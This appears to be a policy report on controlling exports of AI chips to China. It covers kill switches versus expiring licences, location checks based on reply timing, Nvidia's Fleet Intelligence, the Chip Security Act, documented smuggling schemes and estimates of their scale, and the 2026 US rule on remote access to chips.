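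Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. Over the next 12 months, iPhone thefts fell by 25% in New York, 40% in San Francisco and 50% in London, according to officials' figures in MacRumors (2015). But 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities* listed smaller falls of 11% in Oakland and 17% in Austin, and a 32% rise in Seattle.

Thefts might have fallen anyway, and none of these figures has a proper comparison group. But WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reported that thefts of Samsung products rose while thefts of Apple products fell, which is hard to explain by a general drop in crime. This suggests that the lock worked but that some thieves switched to phones without one. If Nvidia's chips had an off-switch and a rival's didn't, smugglers might well switch to the rival's.

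The lock also hasn't ended phone theft, as London's recent figures show. Locked phones still sell for parts, and some buyers think they can defeat the lock. Smugglers probably wouldn't have shipped 40,000 phones to China if the phones had no value there, although a phone connecting to a foreign network doesn't prove that anyone has defeated its lock.

British MPs want Apple, Google and Samsung to block stolen phones from their cloud services worldwide. The police asked for phones to be blocked by their IMEI, and an Apple executive replied that this might miss some of the problems, according to the BBC's *Apple and Google clash with police and MPs over phone thefts*. In March 2026, a Home Office minister said the police were still working with the companies on technical options, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mobile Phones* (2026).

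The comparison with GPUs is seriously limited because a phone's owner wants the lock, and a thief usually has only a few minutes and no laboratory. A smuggled GPU is held by the person the lock is meant to stop, who may have had months to prepare. A GPU can also do useful work offline, while a phone loses most of its value without a network.

Nvidia rejects the comparison with phones, arguing that features for finding or wiping a lost phone are optional software the user controls, whereas a kill switch would be a permanent flaw outside the user's control. This describes lost-phone features fairly but fits network blocking less well, because a phone's current user has no say in whether a network blocks it.

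### China's questions

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. Washington had allowed sales to resume only about two weeks earlier. According to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025), the regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It also referred to calls by US lawmakers for location tracking, which had led to the Chip Security Act. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would allow remote access or control.

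A summons isn't normally a penalty in China. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explained that the likely fines were small, at most 500,000 yuan for a company, but that a formal security review could follow. The American memory maker Micron failed such a review in 2023, and some Chinese companies then had to stop buying from it.

By 12 August, Chinese authorities had discouraged a range of companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Nvidia had hoped to sell hundreds of thousands of them. Beijing may have had motives besides security, since US officials had said publicly that selling the H20 would hold back Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor.

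The regulator's statement offered no technical evidence of a kill switch. Experts said that someone could build one, which is a much weaker claim than that the H20 contains one. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* quotes a more specific denial from Nvidia later that year, that no feature of its GPUs would let Nvidia or a remote actor disable them. Nvidia also said its new monitoring software for data centres could read information from GPUs but not change their settings.

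There is no good reason to think Nvidia is lying, and being caught would do it great harm. Sharma wrote in *'Kill switch'* in November 2026 that there was no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting to remotely disabling chips over an export violation. Nvidia did announce a "kill switch" in September 2026, but it is a security system that isolates misbehaving AI agents (Lacsina, 2026, *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*).

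Still, a foreign buyer can't easily check for a kill switch, because much of the design is secret. Nvidia also holds the key that signs the firmware, so a GPU with no kill switch today could acquire one in an update. The buyer therefore has to trust what Nvidia will sign in future as well as what it has already built. Petrie and colleagues want their sealed box to be fully open source so that rival governments could inspect it.

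### Is an expired licence a kill switch?

Nvidia objects to controls that can disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. Under licensing proposals such as Petrie's security blocks, a chip instead stops working when its permission runs out, and the owner knows roughly when that will be. Petrie's design has no "off" command because nobody could reliably deliver one to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

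The difference matters for security because a remote command requires a way into a working chip, and a hacker who found it could stop the chip in the middle of a job. Under a licensing scheme, a regulator can at most refuse to issue the next licence.

This matters much less to a government worried about depending on the United States, because whoever issues a six-day licence can stop the chip within about a week. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which supports licensing, describes it as a controllable pause button that could halt AI development on chips already in use. The Chinese government could reasonably call that a delayed kill switch.

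*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* ranks this political objection above the technical ones because many states won't accept one party having so much leverage over them. Sharing that power among several countries might help, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

### Stealing or abusing the switch

Nvidia's strongest argument against a kill switch is that hackers could exploit it. The company cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993 and that let officials read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the scheme failed. The parallel is only partial, because a licence doesn't need to reveal anything about the owner's data, but it shows that governments and their contractors can get such designs badly wrong.

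The damage a thief could do with a stolen key depends on what the key signs. A key that signs "off" commands would let the thief shut down every chip those commands can reach, whereas a key that signs licences would let the thief issue unlimited licences. Unlimited licences would defeat the restriction but wouldn't stop anyone's work, so licensing avoids the worst form of the key theft that Nvidia fears.

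The licensing scheme is more vulnerable to losing the key. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips that depended on it would stop working permanently once their licences ran out. Petrie proposes keeping several encrypted backups in widely separated places and storing the keys in hardware built to protect them. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a theft, and probably from a loss too.

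An attacker could also block the licensing service without touching the key. Suppose chips have seven-day licences, with expiry dates spread evenly through the week. If each chip renews only on its last day, about a seventh of them will stop on each day of an outage. Renewing after three days would leave every chip at least four days of licence when the outage begins. Petrie suggests sending licences by satellite or courier in an emergency, which might be manageable for a few large data centres but would be very difficult for thousands of small ones.

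Requiring several regulators to sign each licence makes it harder to steal enough keys to issue one, but it can also make licences easier to block. If any two of three regulators can sign, a thief needs two keys, and the chips stop only if two regulators refuse. A government that wanted protection from American pressure would prefer this arrangement. If all three must sign, a thief needs three keys, but any one regulator can stop every chip, so a government that wanted a veto would prefer that.

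None of this protects owners from a regulator that follows the procedure and makes a bad decision. It might withhold licences to win a trade dispute, or because software misclassified a weather simulation as AI training. The chip has no way to check whether a refusal is fair, though courts and treaties could restrain the regulator.

Governments could at least limit how many people are exposed to this risk. O'Gara and colleagues note that high-end AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips made in 2023, so a licensing rule could exempt gaming cards and nearly all other chips. Hospitals and laboratories that use the high-end chips would still depend on the regulator. A long licence that slows the chip when it expires would be much safer for them than a short one that shuts it off completely, though it would also give a smuggler more time.

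## How can a vendor check which chip is where?

A regulator can withhold a smuggled chip's next licence only if it knows the chip was smuggled. Sales records give the first buyer's address, and an inspector's visit shows where the chip was that day. Location verification, which means remotely checking a chip's approximate location, could cover the months between visits.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours timing how quickly the chip replies to a message. Satellite navigation signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls, according to Transformer. Internet addresses are also unreliable, since a VPN can supply one from another country.

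### A hundred kilometres per millisecond

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond through empty space, and about 200 km through the glass of an optical fibre. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The signal has to travel both ways, so each millisecond allows a distance of at most 100 km:

maximum distance (km) = 100 × round-trip time (ms)

Only the server's clock matters, so the owner gains nothing by setting the chip's clock wrong.

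Suppose an owner says that a chip is in southern Malaysia, halfway between Kuala Lumpur and Singapore. The two cities are about 315 km apart, and the vendor has a server in each. Both servers get a reply in 2.5 milliseconds, so the chip is within 250 km of each city. It must be where the 250 km circles around the two cities overlap, an area about a quarter the size of either circle. The overlap includes much of southern Malaysia and part of the Indonesian island of Sumatra.

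The vendor can therefore rule out Shanghai, but it can't confirm that the chip is in Malaysia. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from both servers, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

The calculated distance is usually too long, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays. In this example, the chip is about 160 km from each server, and a perfect connection would have returned the reply in 1.6 milliseconds. The vendor can send many messages and use the fastest reply, since these delays only add time.

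A private radio link could carry signals faster than fibre, because radio travels through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A cautious vendor would therefore allow 150 km per millisecond of round trip instead of 100. In the Malaysian example, this would widen each circle's radius to 375 km, which would still fall far short of China.

Checking chips in Vietnam would be harder because Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out that the chip was in China, or about 0.9 if the vendor allowed for radio links. A chip in Hanoi could probably reply that quickly over a direct connection, but one in a provincial data centre might not, even if its owner was honest.

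Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have estimated the best accuracy anyone can expect from location checks. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA*, which draws partly on an IEEE Spectrum article, gives their figure as about 20 km. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives it as about 20 miles (32 km), so one of the two has probably mixed up the units. Either accuracy would be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to detect a chip's move from its approved building to one across the road.

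### Near, but never far

Physics sets a minimum time for a chip's reply, but any reply can take longer if the owner adds a delay on purpose or the connection is bad.

A 38-millisecond reply could therefore come from Shanghai, or from a chip in Malaysia with a congested connection. It proves only that the chip is within 3,800 km of the server, an area that includes nearly all of Southeast Asia and much of China and India. An owner can add delay to enlarge that area and hide where the chip is, but not to make the chip look closer.

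El Español describes a system that would raise an alert if a chip approved for Singapore suddenly began replying as fast or as slowly as a chip in China would. That change would justify a phone call, but it wouldn't prove that the chip had moved. It would be better to require owners to show that their chips are close to an approved server. A fast reply would be sufficient proof. If the reply was slow, the owner would have to fix the connection or allow an inspection.

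This works like an allowlist, and it is fair only if every honest owner has a server close enough. According to Transformer, IAPS estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 "landmark" servers near the world's main data centres, each costing about $25,000 a year. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, far less than the billions of dollars' worth of hardware that Megaspeed imported.

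The cost could be lower still, because a demonstration of the method on Nvidia's H100 used servers that Google already rents out. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* notes that a small team of ordinary software engineers built the prototype in a few weeks. So the basic method clearly works, but a demonstration can't show how well it would hold up against an owner trying to defeat it.

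### The right chip has to reply

Any cheap computer in Malaysia could answer a simple message within 2.5 milliseconds, so the server sends a fresh random number for the chip to sign, as in attestation. If the owner used a computer in Malaysia to relay messages to the chip in Shanghai, the detour would add at least 38 milliseconds.

The chip has to sign during the timed exchange. If the vendor timed a simple message and collected the signature afterward, the computer in Malaysia could answer the timed message and the chip in Shanghai could provide the signature later.

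Signing takes time too, which the vendor has to subtract. Suppose signing takes 10 milliseconds and the reply arrives after 12.5. The vendor subtracts 10 and concludes that the chip is within 250 km. But if the owner has found a way to make the chip sign in 8 milliseconds, the signal has really been travelling for 4.5, and the chip could be 450 km away. The safe calculation is

maximum distance (km) = 100 × (total time − fastest possible signing time)

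with both times in milliseconds. Any error in the vendor's estimate of the fastest signing time becomes an error in distance.

This is a serious problem for hardware fingerprints. Tee and Happel's H200 fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds to produce. If an owner could make it run 1% faster than the vendor expected, the 29 milliseconds saved would allow the chip to be up to 2,900 km further away than it seemed. From southern Malaysia, that is far enough to reach Guangzhou.

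To keep the distance error below 100 km, the vendor would have to know the fingerprint's running time to within one millisecond, or about 0.03%. A GPU's clock speed can vary by more than that as the chip heats up. A quicker fingerprint would reduce the error proportionally, so if it took 29 milliseconds, a 1% error in its running time would change the distance estimate by only 29 km.

El Español suggests using signatures, fingerprints and location checks as separate layers, so that a problem with any of them could prompt an investigation. That would make cheating harder. But a fingerprint check that the vendor doesn't time shows only that the right chip is running somewhere.

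### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to such a system in wide use, though Nvidia built it largely to help data centres run smoothly. Customers install an agent on each server. It collects data such as the GPUs' power use, temperature, workload and memory errors, along with data about the server and the network, and sends it all to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Customers view the results on a dashboard.

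Nvidia offers the tool free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only and has published its source code. Customers can save a sample of the output to see what the agent collects.

The tool's attestation covers only Blackwell and newer chips. For the H100 and H200, the vendor has to trust what the owner's server reports.

Nvidia's public descriptions are much vaguer about location. The dashboard groups GPUs into "compute zones", such as servers enrolled at the same physical site or in the same cloud. The announcement of these zones doesn't mention measuring how long replies take. The front page of Nvidia's documentation for the tool lists inventory, integrity and health monitoring, but not location.

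Press accounts go further. According to TRT World, an Nvidia official told reporters in December 2025 that the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) described Fleet Intelligence as combining server data with these delays. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, wrote that it could pinpoint each GPU's location, which timing alone could not do.

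Nvidia may have built the delay check without describing it publicly, or reporters may have assumed that the finished product does everything the official described. If there is no delay check and a compute zone is only a label the customer chooses, a smuggler could enrol a server in Shanghai and label it "Malaysia". The published code should show what the agent measures and sends, but not everything Nvidia's cloud service does with the data.

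It is also unclear who does the checking. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia as saying the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products" for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* describes Nvidia itself as verifying the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer.

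The data passes through a service that Nvidia runs, so the limit on what Nvidia sees is probably its own choice. This matters to an auditor because a customer that produces the report can leave out servers it never enrolled, and the auditor would need Nvidia's sales records to notice.

### From optional to required

In December 2025, Nvidia disclosed the location feature, an optional software update that it had shown privately but not released. The company expected to start with Blackwell chips and was looking at ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations. Jacobs thought the early version of the monitoring software was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to install it.

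Nvidia announced the general release of Fleet Intelligence on 11 May 2026. By November, it was reportedly requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol to become official partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to chips that are hard to buy. These benefits are a strong incentive for a company that wants to grow, but a smuggler might well forgo them to avoid publicity.

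On 30 November, Nvidia announced its requirement for all GPU-focused cloud companies, or "neoclouds", outside the United States. Jensen Huang was due to answer questions from House committees on 1 December and appeared in the Senate on 3 December, so the announcement was probably meant partly for Congress.

Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported a similar number. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no total for the GPUs in use, so outsiders can't work out what share the tool covers. Nvidia also didn't say when the requirement starts, which chips it applies to, or what happens to a company that refuses.

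The obvious penalty would be to stop selling to that company. A neocloud that needs new chips every year would take this seriously, but a shell company that already has its servers and plans to disappear would not.

The requirement also leaves out many buyers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes it as applying to some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI computing. That description excludes distributors, as well as universities and manufacturers that buy GPUs for their own use. Yet Tom's Hardware cites an investigation by C4ADS, a nonprofit research group, which found restricted chips reaching China through research initiatives, shell companies and other routes. A smuggler could perhaps avoid the requirement by not calling itself a cloud company.

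Huang told senators that Nvidia had developed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that he had realised no company could stop it alone. A law could at least cover every buyer and Nvidia's competitors.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The Senate bill would have required high-performance chips in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090 to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists regular location checks among the mechanisms that might qualify. The bill would also have required exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

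The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill would require the Commerce Department to put location verification in place and chip makers to share credible information about diversion. The department would also study further safeguards.

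After the unanimous committee vote, supporters tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June, Huizenga (2026), the Act's lead sponsor in the House, offered an amendment that began with an assessment in which Commerce would identify mechanisms that could reliably show whether a chip had been diverted, and develop incentives for the industry to adopt them. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Act was likely to go into the Senate's defence bill. By November the Senate's bill included the Act, but the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

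As of 5 December 2026, the Act is not law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include it in the final defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cites people familiar with the talks, who said his was the last approval needed to include it and expected the finished text within days. The House and Senate still have to pass the bill, and the president has to sign it.

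Eastland describes the Act as directing Commerce to require a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Because of the "or", Nvidia might be able to comply without timing any replies, since Fleet Intelligence already monitors inventory. Much would then depend on how strictly Commerce wrote the rules.

### Is it worth it?

CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws and supports the Act, cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 advanced AI chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. It argues that BIS lacks the resources to stop them. Location checks would show inspectors which sites they could skip. If weekly checks confirmed that 95% of chips were where they should be, a small team could concentrate on the rest.

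Writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) similarly argues in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that the United States has no idea where its most important technology goes. This slightly overstates the problem, since sellers keep records of serial numbers and sometimes visit customers, but it is close to true for a chip that has changed hands twice.

Chip makers have objected to tracking mainly on grounds of cost and feasibility. In July 2025, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that the requirements could cost too much and still fail, and asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before it passed a law. Eastland notes that an industry group including Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia now requires its own customers to use a tool that it describes as verifying location, which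 makes it hard for the company to keep arguing that tracking can't work.

The objection to the timetable was stronger. The original bill allowed 180 days, but some critics said that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. IAPS replied that location checks could take as little as six months to introduce, and its researchers thought the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. Their estimates are probably right for recent chips, which already contain the key needed to sign replies. The critics' longer estimate applies to new hardware, such as a stronger defence against someone extracting the key.

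The other objection is about trust. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's warning that rushing "complex, costly, and unproven security features" into law could damage global confidence in American chips. Foreign buyers who dislike tracked chips might switch to Huawei. The Chinese regulator's questions about the H20 show that governments worry about tracking, whether or not it is harmless.

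For now, most of those buyers have no other supplier. CAIS Action Fund says Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while Chinese demand for Nvidia's H20 alone was an estimated 1.8 million, so Huawei could hardly supply the rest of the world as well. But chip production can grow, and a vendor's reputation for tracking its customers could outlast the shortage.

The technical fears seem weaker. A delay check requires the chip to sign a random number, which reveals nothing about the owner's data and gives nobody control over the chip. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the bill's text, which rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside an approved area).

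### When a chip doesn't reply

A chip can reply only if it has power and a network connection. A chip in a sealed box can't reply, and neither can one in a data centre that its owner keeps offline for security. When a chip stops replying, the vendor can't tell from that alone whether its server has broken down or the chip is being shipped to China.

The vendor can better distinguish smuggled GPUs from faulty ones by waiting to see which stay silent. Suppose it checks 100,000 GPUs, and on any given day 1,000 are silent for innocent reasons and 100 because smugglers have taken them. Only 9% of the silent GPUs are smuggled, too few to treat silence as proof of smuggling. If 95% of the innocent faults clear up within two weeks, 50 innocent GPUs are still silent, along with the 100 smuggled ones. Two-thirds of the silent GPUs are then smuggled, but the smugglers have had two weeks to deliver them.

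These numbers are invented, and real faults would be harder to deal with because they come in groups. A single broken connection could cut off reports from 5,000 GPUs at once, and a smuggler might time a theft to coincide with planned maintenance.

New servers are a different problem because they may stay in their boxes for months without ever having replied. The vendor could set a deadline for the first reply, perhaps 90 days after delivery, and send someone to count the boxes when a customer misses it. At Megaspeed, location checks would have covered the GPUs that visitors saw running but not the ones in boxes, so Nvidia would have learned little more than it did from the visits, though it would have learned it sooner.

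Even after a chip stops replying, its last reply can help investigators. If the chip last replied from Malaysia on 3 March, they can look at what left the building that week instead of searching two years of shipping records. That could have helped to trace how the Gigabyte servers reached Shanghai.

However, somebody has to act when a chip doesn't reply, or a smuggler can evade the check by unplugging a cable. An expiring licence would make the response automatic, because a chip that didn't prove its location wouldn't get its next licence. But this would also block honest owners whose connection was broken. The Chip Security Act doesn't require any such mechanism, so Nvidia's staff and the agency BIS would have to follow up on missing replies themselves. BIS's lack of inspectors was one of the reasons for wanting location checks.

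## How are restrictions on chips evaded?

An evader has to defeat only one of the four steps in a restriction (recognise, learn, decide, enforce) and will usually pick the easiest. In games, that often means spoofing an identifier. AI chips rarely have to log in anywhere, so their owners have less need for spoofing, and some of the most effective evasions require no technical skill.

### Stickers and dummy servers

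In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of an American server maker, with conspiring to divert servers with restricted GPUs to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, whose allegations prosecutors still have to prove, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, using false documents to make it look as if it would use them itself. It then allegedly had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

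The manufacturer audited the company in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had filled its storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, which looked like the real ones but didn't work. The defendants later prepared some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection, and surveillance cameras recorded two men changing the serial-number stickers on the dummies and their boxes.

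Smugglers seem to have used copied serial numbers before. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news site. The investigation found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines.

A dummy server with the right sticker would match the sales records even if an inspector opened the box, but it would fail once the inspector switched it on and asked its GPUs to sign a fresh random number. If most of the servers in a warehouse are dummies, testing two or three chosen by the inspector would probably be enough to find one. The inspector would need power, some time and a trusted computer, and the GPUs would have to be recent enough to support attestation.

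Dummy servers are a cheap way to fool an inspector who only reads stickers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, identifies the manufacturer as Supermicro and estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, which works out to roughly $250,000 per eight-chip server. If a convincing replica cost $2,000, which is only a guess, it would add less than 1% to the smuggler's costs.

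*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors count the chips in each data centre and then install security cameras to make sure the chips stay there. The footage has to go to someone outside the company. In the alleged scheme, cameras recorded the men preparing the dummies, but the recording could help inspectors only if they saw it.

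### A decoy with the right key

A remote location check is harder to fool because the reply needs the chip's signature. Tee and Happel describe an owner who moves the real chip and leaves a decoy to answer in its place. An owner who managed to extract the chip's private key could put the key in a cheap computer in Malaysia, which would sign each message promptly while the chip ran in Shanghai. The vendor would then be worse off than with no check, because it would have signed but false evidence that the chip had never moved.

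Nvidia's confidential computing, which includes the attestation key, is not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks, according to a company white paper cited by Tee and Happel. This is reasonable for its original purpose of protecting a cloud customer's data, but a smuggler can take the chip to a laboratory and spend months on it. Researchers have published laboratory attacks that extract secrets from other chips, and Tee and Happel think similar attacks could threaten attestation keys.

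An attacker would have to extract each GPU's key separately. At one key a day, a laboratory would need about 27 years to extract the keys from 10,000 GPUs. A government could build more laboratories, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. Hardware fingerprints would remove the need for a key if they prove hard to imitate.

### Chips that never report

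An owner who wants to avoid observation can choose not to install Fleet Intelligence or any other monitoring software, and the GPUs run just as fast without it.

Disconnecting the machines from the internet has slightly bigger drawbacks. Staff have to bring in data and software updates by hand, and the owner can't sell computing power to customers online. This is a serious problem for a cloud company but a minor one for somebody training a model, because training mainly requires fast connections between the GPUs.

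Owners run a greater risk of detection if they keep restricted chips online. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia B300 chips, a Blackwell-generation model banned from export to China, were found exposed on China Telecom's network. They could not have been found this way if they had been offline.

Smugglers can also let a genuine inspection take place and move the chips afterward. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* summarises an account from The Information that suppliers shipped Blackwell servers legally to data centres in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. Dealers then reportedly took the servers apart, got them through customs under false pretences and rebuilt them in China for the AI company DeepSeek. Nvidia said it had no evidence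 of such "phantom data centres".

If the account is true, the visitors saw real chips in the right place, and their reports were accurate until the chips were moved. Regular location checks would have revealed that the chips had stopped replying. The dealers reportedly preferred eight-chip servers because they are easier to move, though the Gigabyte servers that turned up in Shanghai had 72 chips each.

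### Buying under another name

Sellers decide whether to supply a chip mostly based on who orders it, so a buyer who would be refused gets someone else to order it. In another 2026 case, prosecutors charged three people with trying to obtain millions of dollars' worth of restricted chips from a California company and ship them to China through Thailand, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026).

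Small purchases of restricted chips can go unnoticed in large contracts. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The contracts were worth many times the price of a single chip, so someone checking only the buyer and the total could easily miss the chips.

Resale prices give some idea of what intermediaries charge. In one case on Epoch AI's list, about 2,000 chips bought from the manufacturer for $50 million sold for $103 million, a markup of 106%. In another, 4,800 chips bought for $180 million sold for $230 million, a markup of 28%. Those markups would add about $32,000 and $8,000 to the price of a $30,000 chip. Part of that is ordinary profit, so the cost of evading the controls is lower.

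Buyers in China can also choose among many sellers, because selling these chips isn't illegal there. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Export controls have made the chips more expensive in China, but a company with enough money can still get them.

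### How many chips got through?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a newer B200 counts as more than two. The middle estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch combined two separate estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China. The first starts with indictments and news investigations, which describe about 157,000 chips diverted or missing from legitimate suppliers, equivalent to roughly 282,000 H100s. Epoch reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of diversion is detected, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The middle result was 530,000.

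The second estimate starts with the market in China. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The middle result was about 700,000 chips.

The two results are fairly close, which is encouraging, but both are based on weak evidence. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in the first list. Neither case is proven, and Epoch considers it possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. The detection rate is even less certain, because Epoch based it partly on how often investigators catch tax evasion and corporate fraud.

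Large-scale smuggling very probably took place. Epoch's middle estimate of smuggling corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips, more than four times the number of GPUs that Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence covered in November 2026. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies used without importing them.

### Renting instead of smuggling

Suppose a Malaysian data centre legally buys 1,000 H100s. It installs Fleet Intelligence, and its GPUs pass attestation every day and respond to location checks sent from Singapore within a few milliseconds. A Chinese AI company then rents all 1,000 over the internet. Every check still passes and the information reported is still accurate, because the restriction applies to the chip, and renting it out doesn't change it.

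Better telemetry wouldn't solve this, because the readings don't show who the customer is. The data centre's accounts record a name, but it may be only that of a shell company.

Until recently, much of this business appeared to be legal. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Renting therefore defeated the purpose of the controls without clearly breaking them. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that renting could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

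### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule on 16 November 2026 that it said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around existing restrictions (*News and Updates*, 2026). The rule took effect three days later (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries.

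BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on each chip's maximum speed and the size of the numbers it handles. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100s or 334 B200s would exceed it. The 1,000 H100s in the Malaysian example would therefore be over the limit.

The supplier has to ask how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. This is an improvement, because a supplier could previously protect itself by not asking.

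The rule also covers chips already installed in data centres. An owner who later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit needs permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Providers already above the limit must get a licence within 90 days to continue, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That gives them until mid-February 2027.

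Nvidia had already told data-centre operators in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could meet that condition while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the number the US government allows without a licence.

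The rule still has gaps. It doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could also rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres. That would be good enough to run finished models, but training one large model requires GPUs that can exchange data quickly. BIS counts linked sites together, so connecting them to train a model would bring them under a single limit.

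Enforcement will depend on customer records, which a dishonest customer can falsify much as a dishonest buyer can. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far.

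### Traces in the published models

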